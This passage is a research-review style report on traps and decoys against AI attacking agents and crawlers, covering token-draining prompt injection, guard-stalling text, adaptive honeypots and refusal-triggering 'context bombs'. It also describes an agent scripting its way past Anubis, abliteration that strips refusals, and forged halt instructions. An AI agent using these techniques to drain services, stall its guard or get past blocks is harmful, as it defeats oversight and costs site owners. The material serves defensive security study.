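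That kind of protection lasts until crawler operators change their software. When kernel.org installed Anubis at difficulty 4, the crawlers stopped coming for a few months, then returned with correct answers. Raising the difficulty to 5 kept them away for a few more months, until they solved that too. By August 2026, a third of the site's six million daily requests included a solved challenge. Ryabitsev can't be certain which of these came from people, but he estimates that only about 2% of the site's traffic is legitimate.

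Anubis still blocks the other two-thirds. If those requests had got through and each page had taken the same processing power, the site would have needed about 42 of its 90 cores for crawlers instead of 14. Its administrators are now switching off features that use a lot of processing power or create too many addresses to crawl, at least for visitors who haven't logged in.

An AI agent can get past Anubis even if its operator hasn't prepared for it. In July 2026, while working on a change to Linux, Zakaria asked an AI agent to read a discussion in the kernel's mailing-list archive. The agent encountered an Anubis challenge and wrote a program that solves it directly, or opens a browser if that fails. Zakaria had to pay for the tokens to write the program only once, and has since published it for anyone to use.

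## 2025 to 2026: draining agents through reasoning and tool output, and the limits set against it

Proof of work uses a visitor's processor time but hardly any tokens. Researchers studying attacks on ordinary AI services found much stronger ways to use up tokens. In these attacks, someone plants text where a chatbot or coding assistant will read it, which raises the bill for whoever pays for the model. A defender can plant text for a hostile agent in the same way, so defenders can also learn from the findings what a trap could drain.

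An attacker who drains an ordinary service often wants the model to finish its task correctly, so that the user notices nothing. *OTora*, a framework for staging such attacks, calls this "Reasoning-Level Denial-of-Service". A defender, by contrast, wants the hostile agent to fail. Most of the largest increases in resource use that researchers measured came from agents that still finished their task, so a hostile agent drained to the same degree could still break in.

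### Planted problems and endless answers

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Providers charge for the tokens in these steps at the output price and often hide them from the user. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) made models write many more reasoning tokens by placing decoy problems in web pages or files that the models consulted.

A good decoy problem takes a model a long time to solve, but it need not be hard for people. Three reasoning models spent an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku and 8,923 on a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models go on longest when a problem has many small steps they can check, because they try again after each mistake. The planted text also had to give the model a plausible reason to solve the problem.

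The tests covered nine models, using questions about facts and short stories. OpenAI's o1 went from 570 reasoning tokens to 7,150 on one set of questions, a 13-fold increase, and from 160 to 7,440 on another, a 46-fold increase. The second multiplier is larger mainly because o1 used fewer tokens on those questions to begin with. The decoy added about 7,000 tokens each time, which would cost 14 cents at the Opus 5.5 output price.

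Coding agents also worked on the decoys, which were most effective in skill files, the instructions that extend what an agent can do. Reasoning rose from 186 to 795 tokens in Codex, from 225 to 622 in Claude Code, and from 722 to 9,175 in OpenCode, an open-source agent running the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. Codex and Claude Code also wrote 7,000 to 8,000 more tokens of other output, as they created extra files to work on the decoy. All three agents still passed every test of the software they had been asked to write.

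Newer models were no more resistant. Under the same attack, Claude 3.7 wrote 1,710 reasoning tokens and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote 3,900.

Three commercial and open-source detectors of malicious prompts flagged none of the decoys. Having another model paraphrase the text first cut the reasoning on a general-purpose decoy from 3,710 tokens to 250, but the model then answered 50% of questions correctly, compared with 60% without an attack. A hostile operator could also paraphrase, but might lose a password or version number that the agent needs exactly.

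In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for short prompts that make a model write almost without end. Their program submits a prompt of about 20 tokens, measures the length of the answer and adjusts the prompt. It got answers of more than 4,000 tokens from the eight models they tested. On DeepSeek R1, the search cost about two cents.

They then sent 100 such prompts, at ten per minute, to their own server, which ran a small model on four graphics cards. Each prompt initially kept the server busy for about four minutes. After 80 prompts the cards ran out of memory and many requests failed. Across their experiments, servers produced as few as 1% of their normal tokens per second, and delays grew up to a hundredfold. A criminal who runs several agents on one server has the same weakness, because a stuck agent slows the others.

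A defender would struggle to exploit this because the search needs access to the model, and a defender rarely knows which model is attacking. Prompts made for one model mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models. Li and colleagues also controlled the entire prompt, whereas a trap supplies only part of what the agent reads.

### Tools that demand more calls

Providers limit the length of a single answer, so an attacker who wants to drain more must spread the attack over several answers. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered tool servers to return the right result only after the agent had called them several times and written a large amount of useless text in each call. They tested this on six models with 464 requests in a simulated agent. The models wrote an average of between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per request, and 76% to 96% of the attacks succeeded,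 meaning that the agent wrote the useless text and still completed its task. Other work on the same hardware ran at about half its normal speed.

The table compares some of these results with those for planted problems. The last column gives the cost of the additional tokens at the Opus 5.5 output rate, whichever model generated them.

| Attack and model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Multiplier | Added cost |
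|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problem, o1, first question set | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | $0.13 |
| Planted problem, o1, second question set | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | $0.15 |
| Planted problem, OpenCode | 722 | 9,175 | 13 | $0.17 |
| Repeated tool calls, Seed-32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | $1.67 |
| Repeated tool calls, Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | $1.14 |

Mistral Large had ten times the multiplier of Seed-32B but wrote fewer tokens. Both models wrote a lot for an attack of about six calls. The first six steps of the endless folder tree would cost an agent's owner about eight cents on Opus 5.5 with caching. A trap that makes the agent write therefore costs the owner money much faster than one that only gives it text to read.

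Agents with a command line avoided most of the writing that this kind of trap demands. Dong and Lu (2026), in *Clawdrain*, put a similar trap into a skill for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and paid for the resulting usage. The largest version demanded at least 10,000 items of padding, but no model wrote more than 5,333 tokens in total, because the agents wrote short scripts to produce the padding. DeepSeek V4 Flash started scripting early, and its consumption hardly changed when the trap demanded 40 times as much padding per call.

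The agents still had to reread their growing history at every call. Input rose from 13,337 tokens to 218,697 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 54,011 to 154,844 on DeepSeek, and from 60,593 to 310,394 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. These 3- to 16-fold increases are far below the simulator's, partly because a real assistant starts with a long prompt. Claude's run cost $1.01 at full list price, but about 295,000 of its input tokens came from the cache, so Anthropic's usual discount would bring the bill nearer to 22 cents. The run also failed to return the right result, which is what a defender would want.

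*Persistent Billable State* (2026) gives a much larger multiplier for rereading. Across 243 runs, an agent's total input reached as much as 14,293 times the input of its first call. That figure depends heavily on how long the session lasts and how short the first prompt is. In a controlled comparison, keeping tool replies in full instead of shortening them added 21% to 36% to the cost of a session. An operator who shortens them can avoid that increase but still pays most of the bill.

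### Stalling the model that guards an agent

Some agents have to wait for a second model, called a guard, to check each action before they carry it out. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text in web pages, files and messages that kept the guard analysing instead of deciding. In tests on eight models, the guards wrote 13 to 63 times as much as usual. Six earlier methods, including OverThink and ThinkTrap, lengthened the analysis by at most 20%, because a guard inspects an unrelated puzzle instead of trying to solve it. Like a guard, an attacking agent has a narrow task, so a trap for it probably has to look like part of the break-in.

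Zhou and colleagues then attacked four kinds of working agent. Delays peaked at 18 times the normal length for an agent operating a desktop computer, 131 times for a web agent and 148 times for a group of agents working together. In the group, one check took more than 12 minutes. Other agents sharing the guard waited about two minutes each, and the group's output fell by 23%.

The owner of a guard with a time limit must decide what happens when time runs out. The web agent completed five of ten shopping tasks with no attack. Under attack, with a 30-second limit, it completed six if late verdicts counted as approval and three if they counted as refusal. Counting them as approval let the agent submit an unchecked payment. An ordinary company might find neither choice acceptable, but a criminal can choose approval or run no guard. This kind of trap therefore threatens a hostile agent mainly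 when its operator uses a commercial product with a built-in guard or has added a second model to look for decoys.

### Filters, repetition checks and time slices

Operators of AI services have tried to recognise a drain before it gets expensive, and hostile operators can use the same methods. Li and colleagues tested a check that stops a model's answer when too many short sequences of words recur in it. The service still collapsed after a few dozen of their prompts, because the answers repeated the same ideas in different words and the check missed them. The check also slowed the service from the start, since it had to read every answer. An endless folder tree would get past such a check even more easily, because the names are always new.

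Scheduling in fixed slices worked better. The server lets each request produce 1,024 tokens, then moves it to the back of the queue. This kept the service running during an attack by one client, but it also interrupted legitimate requests that needed long answers. Li and colleagues warn that several attacking clients could still congest the queue. For a criminal with a private server, slices would stop one trapped agent from blocking the rest, but the trapped agent would still use as many tokens in total.

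*SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that inspects a prompt before the main model sees it. The filter first compares the prompt with known attacks, then searches it for known attack fragments, and finally has another language model judge it. On four types of attack it scored between 95 and 100 on F1, a measure out of 100 that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. A filter that looks for statistically unusual text scored only 37 on the type written in fluent language.

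SHIELD's three stages take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds. A harmless prompt has to pass all of them, so checking every step of a 100-step run would add nearly three minutes. The judging model can itself be drained, so Sivaroopan and colleagues suggest giving it a small output limit. When an attack gets through, the system finds the harmful fragment and adds it to its collection. A hostile operator who used this method could learn from one target's traps and avoid copies of them elsewhere. However, a list of folders does not demand the excessive computation that SHIELD looks for in prompts.

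### What a hard cap does

A cap ends a run after a set number of tokens, steps or dollars, whether or not anyone has recognised the trap. Li and colleagues found that a cap of 128 tokens per answer kept a shared server stable but a cap of 256 did not. Many legitimate answers need more than 128 tokens. In the tests for *Beyond Max Tokens*, caps on tokens and tool calls limited the bill, but the altered servers still got agents to use much of what the caps allowed. *Persistent Billable State* describes four limits, on prompt size, prompt growth, further calls and total spending, which the harness applies before it returns a tool's reply to the model. These limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks in replay, but a live attacker might adapt to them.

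A lower cap on tool calls reduces what a hostile operator can lose to a trap, but it makes the attack more likely to fail because the trap has fewer calls to use up. Suppose again that a break-in needs ten tool calls. If the cap is 100, a trap has to absorb 91 calls to end the attack. If the cap is 30, it has to absorb only 21. With the token counts used earlier for the folder tree, a run on Opus 5.5 costs $3.05 if it reaches the cap of 100 and 51 cents if it reaches the cap of 30.

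The operator can then start again. In the Mantis tests, which capped each run at 30 rounds, agents facing the file-server tarpit captured the flag in five of 150 runs, or one in 30. If each new run independently had the same chance of success, the operator would need 30 runs on average and would pay about $15 for the 29 failures. Running 100 agents at once would give a 97% chance that at least one captured the flag, would cost at most $51, and would take about as long as a single run.

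As with CHeaT's traps, repeated runs aren't independent, so blind restarts help less than calculated. But an operator who reads the log can tell the next run to avoid the port where the last one used up its budget. The operator has then lost 51 cents and some time. To do more, the defender needs several traps, or one that the operator can't easily describe to the next agent.

### Budgets for each subtask and a limited number of restarts

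*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured how budgets affect an agent under attack and how much restarts help it recover. The harness divides a job into fixed subtasks and gives each a fixed token budget based on usage in ordinary runs. Retrying or renaming a subtask doesn't renew its budget. If the budget runs out, or the agent keeps repeating calls without progress, the harness stops the subtask. It may then retry the subtask with tokens from a shared recovery pool that never refills. The new attempt starts with facts the harness has verified, without the suspect material.

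The tests used customer-service tasks, such as changing airline bookings, and the model Qwen3.8-Flash. In the table, the token counts come from the strongest version of each attack, while the success rates cover all versions.

| Attack | Tokens per task without the system | Tokens per task with it | Tasks completed, no recovery | Tasks completed, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool replies | 912,800 | 211,000 | 23% | 64% |
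| Junk that stays in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | 21% | 58% |
| Repeated errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 31% | 55% |

The system saved 77% of the tokens in the first case, 23% in the second and 5% in the third. It did little harm when there was no attack. Qwen completed 76% of tasks with or without it, and token use rose by 0.2%. On a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, completion rose from 83% to 86% and token use fell slightly. Under the strongest junk attack, however, Qwen completed 43% of tasks with the system and 57% without it.

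Without recovery, the attacks cut completion from 76% to between 21% and 31%, so a trap that triggers such limits can stop an agent from completing much of its work. Recovery restored more than half of the loss in all three cases and used less than 40% of the pool of reserved tokens. A criminal could copy both the budgets and the pool in their own harness.

The verified facts are harder for an intruder to copy. Chen and colleagues' harness checks each subtask against trusted records, such as the airline's own bookings, and an intruder has no such records for someone else's network. The intruder's harness can test whether a password opens an account, but the account may belong to a decoy. A restarted agent may therefore begin with false information from the trap that stopped the previous one.

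## 2026: decoys that grow as the attacking agent explores

By 2026, newer models ignored most fixed traps. In the study that introduced AgentSnare, first posted in July, Wang and colleagues had four models attack 15 web applications with and without 13 planted traps, which they adapted from the work of Ayzenshteyn and colleagues and Pasquini and colleagues. The agents broke in in 29 of 60 cases both with and without the traps, and each model's total was also the same: 13 for Claude Opus 4.6, 11 for GLM-5.3, three for GPT-5.4 and two for MiniMax M3. The traps made no difference to these totals because eight had no visible effect on what the agents did, and the other five each took up only one or two calls before the agent went back to the real flaw.

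Six traps failed because they were irrelevant to what the agent was pursuing. An agent already testing a web form had no use for a comment claiming that the server had Heartbleed, a famous flaw in encryption software. Five were too easy to disprove. For example, after reading CHeaT's note about an account with a weak password, the agent checked the server's list of accounts, found no such user and moved on. The last two used control characters to disguise a version number and a password, but the agents recovered the true text, and by then they had better evidence from an exploit that worked.

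The traps in this test were hidden comments and similar text in web pages. None was a working service like Mantis's endless folder tree, so the result is little evidence of whether a current model would leave such a tree. It does show that an agent that checks a planted clue finds nothing behind it.

### How AgentSnare invents a server

AgentSnare leads the attacking agent to a fake server and extends that server as the agent explores. A proxy in front of the real application adds the address of a passwordless SSH maintenance login to response headers, page comments, robots.txt and a few decoy files, where penetration testers routinely look. The proxy doesn't change how the real application handles requests, so the application's flaw stays open to attack.

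Suppose the agent logs in and tries to read a configuration file that AgentSnare hasn't generated yet. AgentSnare gives a small language model the command, the history of the session, a profile of the real application and a record of every fact the fake server has revealed so far. The software also lists what the agent could plausibly discover next. A configuration file may contain a password, for example, but shouldn't give the agent an unrelated way to gain administrator rights.

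The model proposes the contents of the file, perhaps the address of an internal database and the name of a deployment account. It also lists the facts these contents imply, such as the existence of that database and account. An ordinary program then checks that the text looks like the output of the command, agrees with the record and contains no real secrets. If the proposal fails, the agent gets an error message that adds no new facts. If it passes, the program adds the facts to the record and shows the agent the file.

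From then on, the program answers questions about the file from the record, without calling the model. If the agent deletes the file, it stays deleted. Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026) report in *Make the Adversary Spend More* that their early prototype had no such record and relied on a language model to keep track of a fake server from the conversation. It confused files with folders and printed parts of its own reasoning on the attacker's screen.

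Wang and colleagues trained the small, four-billion-parameter model on simulated break-ins. DeepSeek-V4-Flash played both attacker and defender, with separate histories so that neither side saw the other's reasoning. For each command from the attacker, the defender wrote three possible replies. The simulator tried four attacker reactions to each reply and kept the reply that most often led the attacker to continue exploring the decoy. The attacker then sent its next command, and this repeated for up to 100 rounds. The simulations produced 503 usable break-ins with 24,807 chosen replies. The small model therefore learned to write replies that keep an agent exploring, within the limits that the checking program enforces.

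### Delay, Divert and Defuse

Wang and colleagues defined three measures of a decoy's hold on an agent:

Delay = calls to the decoy / all calls

Divert = calls to the decoy after the agent first enters it / all calls after that entry

Defuse = claims of success based on evidence from the decoy / all valid claims of success

In an invented run of 20 calls, the agent spends calls 1 to 5 on the real site and logs in to the decoy with call 6. Of the remaining 14 calls, nine go to the decoy, four go to the real site and one runs a script on the agent's own machine. Delay is 10/20, or 50%, and Divert is 9/14, or 64%. The agent claims success three times, and two of those claims are based on a password it found in the decoy, so Defuse is 2/3, or 67%.

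If the third claim describes a real break-in, the attack succeeded despite these respectable scores. Wang and colleagues therefore also counted real break-ins with the checks built into CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known flaws in real web applications.

### Sixty cases without a break-in

The 15 applications were a random sample of the benchmark's 40, all with flaws rated critical. The attacking agent was a recent version of PentestGPT, running on each of the four models with a limit of 200 calls. Each model attacked each application three times under each defence, and the application counted as exploited if any of the three runs succeeded.

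| Defence | Delay | Divert | Defuse | Exploited, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 29 |
| 13 fixed traps | – | – | – | 29 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 19.9% | 28.9% | 19 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 34.3% | 71.4% | 13 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 57.2% | 89.5% | 0 |

Cowrie is a widely used honeypot that imitates an SSH server with prepared files and scripted replies. It is easy to detect. When Cantelli-Forti and colleagues ran 13 ordinary commands on a standard installation, several returned "command not found" and a port scanner crashed on first use. HoneyLLMd uses a language model, here GPT-5.4-mini, to write replies that depend on the stage of the attack. Both decoys used the same advertised login as AgentSnare, so the differences come from what the agents found after logging in.

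The absence of break-ins is impressive, but even without the decoys the attackers succeeded in only 29 of the 60 cases. If those 29 were independent, a true success rate of up to about 12% would still be consistent with that result. All three decoys also depend on the agent following the signposts to the SSH login. If it never does, the application has no added protection.

Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the system and tested it against another model, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, which exploited six of the 15 applications when they had no defence. It again exploited none against the full system. It exploited three when the system's small model lacked its special training. When GPT-6 Luna, a stronger general-purpose model, replaced the small model, the attacker exploited one application with the record of facts in place and four without it. The record and the training each seem to have protected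 about three applications, though with only 15 in the test, that difference could be partly luck.

### What a trapped session costs the defender

Trapping one agent used about 134,000 of the defender's tokens. Wang and colleagues calculate that this would cost 72 cents on GPT-6 Sol and $3.61 on GPT-6 Astra. An attacker who sent 32 agents at once could make the defender spend between $81 and $485 an hour, so this kind of defence is itself vulnerable to resource exhaustion. Even the cheaper hosted models they considered cost up to about a third of a dollar per session.

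Running the small model on the defender's own graphics card removes the per-token fee. The decoy answered a typical command in about 160 milliseconds, whether it had one visitor or 32. The calculation leaves out the cost of the card and its electricity, which a small website would have to pay for even in months without an attack.

The study doesn't report what the attackers paid, but AgentSnare absorbed up to about a hundred calls per run, so the earlier example of a hundred steps in a folder tree allows a rough estimate. Those steps cost the attacker $3.05 on Opus 5.5 with caching. Hosting the decoy on Opus 5.5 too would cost $1.44, making the attacker's cost about twice the defender's. The real ratio is probably lower, because the decoy's replies appear to be shorter than the 2,000 tokens per step in the example.

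In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) built decoys of 16 web applications, used a language model to answer every request, and sent several attacking agents at them. The agents made 78.5 requests on average, compared with 30.7 when the decoy followed fixed rules, and the decoys cost less to run than most of the agents. The tests measured how long a decoy can hold an agent, but they couldn't show whether it protects anything because there was no real target for the agents to return to.

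Cantelli-Forti and colleagues cut their decoy's token use from about 13,100 per session to 4,900 by letting Cowrie answer the commands it could handle, storing earlier replies for reuse and shortening the prompt. They propose judging every decoy by the ratio between the attacker's and defender's costs, counting staff time and risk among the defender's, but so far they have measured only the defender's side.

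### WebMaze: a fake site behind the real pages

AgentSnare works only if the agent accepts an invitation to a different service. *WebMaze* (Zeng, Luo and Li, 2026) puts the entrances in the website's own pages and models them on elements the site already uses. If the site has hidden forms, WebMaze adds another with the same styling. If a script contains the address of the site's data service, WebMaze inserts a line with a plausible backup address. Some sites place tiny links near the edge of a page to load content early, and WebMaze can add a one-pixel link there. A scanner that avoided all such elements would miss genuine parts of the site.

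Each entrance leads to a decoy site that WebMaze generates in advance. WebMaze copies the layout of the real pages, uses a language model to fill the decoy pages with suitable text, and links them to one another. The decoy site has working forms and its own database, so an agent can create an account there and find it again later. Decoy pages can't send requests to the real application's data services.

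Zeng and colleagues tested three scanners that use language models to explore websites: AWE, HackingBuddyGPT and YuraScanner. They ran each scanner with two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, against 12 applications, three times per combination, for 216 runs in total. On average, 93.0% of the different pages that a scanner requested were decoys.

That figure is less decisive than it sounds, because most of the pages were decoys. WebMaze adds between 1.5 and 8.1 decoy pages for every real one, so a scanner that picked pages at random would have chosen decoys about 79% of the time on the average application.

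The number of vulnerable pages the scanners reached is better evidence. Three of the applications are training sites with known flaws. Each cell in the table gives the share of vulnerable pages reached with no defence, with CHeaT's planted text, and with WebMaze, in that order.

| Scanner | DVWA | Mutillidae | OWASP Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWE | 100% / 92% / 0% | 12% / 10% / 4% | 100% / 100% / 0% |
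| HackingBuddyGPT | 100% / 92% / 0% | 47% / 19% / 5% | 100% / 11% / 0% |
| YuraScanner | 100% / 100% / 0% | 12% / 25% / 4% | 74% / 75% / 1% |

These reductions are large, and they matter because an agent has to reach a vulnerable page before it can attack it. Zeng and colleagues didn't measure how many break-ins the decoys prevented. The real pages stayed accessible throughout, and a scanner with more time might have come back to them. AWE and YuraScanner had 20 minutes per run, and HackingBuddyGPT had 100 rounds. Unlike in the AgentSnare tests, lost time is enough to explain the results, because the scanners explored a site page by page and used up their budget on fake pages.

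The entrances affect some scanners much more than others. AWE and HackingBuddyGPT guess addresses from a list of common names, and many of their guesses hit decoys even without a link. YuraScanner follows links, and its share of decoy pages fell from 89% to 9% when Zeng and colleagues removed the simpler entrances, such as separate hidden links.

There is little evidence on how WebMaze affects ordinary users. One of the three researchers browsed each application with and without the entrances and noticed no difference. Nobody tested it with visitors who didn't know about it, with screen readers, or with harmless AI agents, which read the same page code as the scanners. The site's owner also has to store the decoys, which took up 6 to 61 times as much space as the original pages.

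### The "Gingerbread House": moving the attacker to a copy

Both systems leave the real application within the agent's reach. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, from November 2026, describes a defence that cuts off access to it once the agent reveals itself. Each application has an isolated copy, called the shadow, with its own storage and a fake secret. A router sends each visitor to either the real application or the shadow.

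Before any attack, two Claude Opus 4.8 agents prepare the decoys. One reads the application's source code and lists up to ten places where an attacker would probably strike. The other designs fake pages, hints that point to them, and canaries (fake passwords and keys). During an attack, the router follows fixed rules and calls no model. It marks a visitor as a suspect after a request that looks like an attack or a burst of requests for pages that don't exist. It confirms the visitor as an attacker if they open a decoy, use a canary, or send an attack to one of the predicted places. The router sends the confirming request and all the visitor's later ones to the shadow, where decoy replies take two to four seconds to arrive.

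The developers tested this on all 40 CVE-Bench applications and on 20 new ones that they hadn't used when designing the system. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an open-source attack framework running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ARTEX came out in July 2026, and criminals and spies had it by late August. In every run, the attacker had instructions to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts.

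| Attacker and applications | Real target compromised, no defence | Real target compromised, with defence | Exploit worked on the shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| ARTEX, new applications | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Only 31 of ARTEX's 40 defended runs on CVE-Bench were valid, mainly because ARTEX tried to use a forbidden web tool in the others. None of the recorded invalid runs compromised the target either.

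The last column shows why the real applications were protected. ARTEX still found working exploits about as often as before on some applications and a little less often on others, but it used them on the shadow copy. The router typically confirmed ARTEX as an attacker after five or six requests, within half a minute, and the shadow then served more than 90% of its traffic. In two of the 31 valid runs on CVE-Bench, a few attack requests reached the real application first, but none broke in.

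In an augmented version, Opus 4.8 also invented new decoys on the shadow copy during the attack, which cost nearly $2 per attack, and the router followed stricter rules. Break-ins by Opus 4.8 as the attacker fell from five to one, which could be chance, and ARTEX already had none. Decoys that grow therefore brought no clear benefit in this design. The fixed plan cost between $2.00 and $2.40 per application, plus the cost of running a second copy.

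The defence is weakest at telling attackers apart from other visitors. In the tests, each attacker had its own entry point, so the router never had to do this. On the open internet, an attacker can change address every few requests, as AI crawlers already do, and the router would treat it as a new visitor each time. The router would still catch a recognisable attack on a place that the plan had predicted. But on CVE-Bench the plans named the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 cases. In the other 17, the protection depended on the attacker touching something else first.

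An honest user mistakenly confirmed as an attacker would be stuck on the fake site. In 117 of the test runs, a harmless crawler followed links. The router flagged it as suspicious twice, because of broken links on one application, but never confirmed it as an attacker. However, the crawler didn't log in, search or upload anything. The developers also didn't test whether blocking a confirmed attacker would have protected the application equally well.

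### Lost calls or false success

The "Gingerbread House" protected its applications by controlling where requests went, which worked even when the agent wasn't fooled. Opus 4.8 never reported a planted secret as genuine in 80 defended runs, yet its break-ins fell sharply. ARTEX was fooled more often, reporting a fake secret as real on 30 of 120 defended tasks. In 20 of those cases it had no working exploit, and in five its report correctly identified something else as a decoy. An operator who receives such a report may act on it, which is a separate benefit to the defender.

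AgentSnare's effect is harder to explain by lost calls, because half of the agents' calls still went outside the decoys. In a full run of 200, that left about a hundred calls for the real application and for work on the agent's own machine, which would be plenty for many attacks. The agents that lost the most calls also did not always do worst. HoneyLLMd absorbed 34% of Opus 4.6's calls and 25% of GLM-5.3's, yet Opus still exploited seven applications, down from 13, while GLM fell from 11 to three. In the test without special training, Delay dropped by only four percentage points, or about eight calls in 200, which seems too few to explain why three more applications were exploited.

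False success is the more likely explanation, since 648 of the 724 claims that agents made under AgentSnare rested on evidence from the decoy. An agent that believes it has already broken in has less reason to keep testing the real site. But false success can't be the full explanation either. The agents made about four claims per run, so one false success didn't usually end the attack, and Opus 4.6 broke into seven applications behind HoneyLLMd even though 81% of its claims there were false. Giving the trapped agents another 200 calls and seeing whether the break-ins return would help to separate the two causes.

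When the real flaw is easy to find, an optional decoy protects much less. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026), a study by a different group, tested an adaptive decoy page placed beside a page with a genuine SQL injection flaw. Eight attacking agents, each on two models, succeeded in 46 of 48 runs with no defence and in 38 with the adaptive decoy. A fixed decoy made the agents use more tokens and time, but they still succeeded in 44 runs.

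Ghifiardi (2026) saw the same thing on a small scale in *Optional Traps*. An agent running on a 9.7-billion-parameter model ignored every decoy, read a key that the server was leaking by mistake, and had the protected records after six requests. In a larger test with a smaller model, closing the leak cut successful thefts from 20 of 20 to none. Putting a canary where the leak had been couldn't reduce thefts further, but it identified the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. In a separate trial, a legitimate agent that already had the right key used the planted key instead, and the system shut the agent out.

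Wasting an attacker's effort can protect a target when the attacker has many things to check and a fixed budget. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search source code for unknown flaws. Confirming a suspected flaw took the agents about 11 times as much effort as first suspecting it. The researchers' tool, RedHerring, adds harmless code that resembles a real vulnerability and takes a great deal of effort to rule out.

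It does this by putting the dangerous step behind a condition that no input can meet. For example, the program might continue only if some number x satisfies

x² ≡ A (mod N),

meaning that x² and A leave the same remainder when divided by N. The defender makes N by multiplying two secret primes and picks an A for which no solution exists. With the toy values N = 77 and A = 6, somebody who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can settle the matter at once: square numbers leave a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, never 6. With large enough primes, nobody knows a practical way to tell from N and A alone. An agent can read the code, run it and try inputs for as long as it likes without proving that the path is dead.

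Across 33 open-source projects and five models, agents with the same budget found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real flaws when RedHerring had added decoys, and they spent 31% to 51% of their output tokens on the decoys. Warning an agent about the decoys helped only slightly, and it still found 37.2% fewer flaws. These decoys never change, so a trap doesn't have to grow to work on current models. It has to take a lot of effort to disprove, and the agent must have a better use for that effort. An attacker with a larger budget recovers some of the lost flaws, and one who needs only a single flaw may still find it.

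## July to October 2026: tests of what traps cost current models

Most of the tests of adaptive decoys used websites. An intruder with a foothold in a company's cloud account instead searches its storage, passwords and permissions for a way to gain more access. In 2026, Tracebit published several studies of AI agents doing this. It has a commercial interest in the results because it sells canaries for cloud accounts and has started to build the traps into its product.

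In an earlier benchmark, Tracebit had found that canaries reliably detected attacking agents but left little time to respond. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that the strongest models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and that the canaries gave defenders a head start of about eight minutes. Tracebit therefore looked for decoys that would also stop or slow an attack.

### July: text that makes an agent halt

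Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes short strings that trigger a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and many providers also check a model's input and output. Tracebit placed a string about a sensitive subject in a canary, a fake entry in the account's store of passwords and keys. When an agent reads the entry, the string enters its prompt, and either the model refuses to continue or the provider returns an error. The defender also gets an alert.

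The subject that worked depended on the model. Strings about dangerous biology stopped Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Strings in Chinese about politically sensitive topics often stopped Chinese models running on Chinese providers' servers. Tracebit mostly avoided text about hacking, because an agent that has reached the canary has already shown that it will hack.

Many strings that cause a refusal when sent alone fail during an attack, when the agent's context holds tens of thousands of tokens of other text. Tracebit screened candidate strings cheaply by giving agents routine maintenance tasks in a small simulated account, then tried the best strings in a full test. Adding phrases from prompt injection, such as a fake urgent notice to the agent, often helped.

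The full test used an account on Amazon Web Services (AWS) with about 300 resources. Its misconfigurations opened ten attack paths, from collecting stored passwords to taking control of the whole account. Each agent started with the keys of a user with few rights and had instructions to act as an authorised tester, explore everything and avoid attention where possible. Tracebit scored 152 runs on five models, or about 15 runs per model with the canary and 15 without it.

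| Result | No canary | Canary with a string |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Runs that also left a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| Runs that completed any attack path | 91% | 15% |
| Attack paths completed per run | 1.53 | 0.16 |

Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of undefended runs and in none of the runs with the canary. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, but the share of its runs that completed any path still fell from 80% to 22%. The undefended account had no canaries, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the string from that of the decoy that carried it. The decoy probably contributed little, because agents in Tracebit's October tests reached an objective in 70 of 71 runs with ordinary canaries in place.

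A string of this kind is closer to a block hidden deep inside the account than to a tarpit, because it wastes almost none of the attacker's resources and may even save the attacker money by ending the run early. The operator can start again, perhaps with a harness that removes suspicious text before the model reads it. The defender's own AI agents might also halt if they read an entry containing the string.

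The method works only if the model refuses to continue or the provider's checks stop it. An attacker who downloads a model and runs it privately avoids the provider's checks, and can also edit the model to make refusals rarer, a process called abliteration. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models*, from September, reports that the July strings failed against both an abliterated version of Qwen3.8-27B and the ordinary one, so abliteration can't be the whole explanation. The strings were mainly a way to trigger providers' checks, and Tracebit had already failed to trigger Qwen's safeguards in July.

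In initial tests, a forged instruction to halt stopped both the original model and the abliterated version, which had its refusals removed. This method doesn't rely on the model's safeguards, but it is a prompt injection, and developers are training models to resist those. Removing the refusals also didn't produce a better attacker. Across 82 runs in total, the abliterated model gained administrator access in 2.3% of its runs, compared with 20.5% for the original, although the two setups differed in other ways too.

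### October: nine traps and seven models

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) extends the name "context bomb" to nine traps that mainly mislead the agent or give it useless work.

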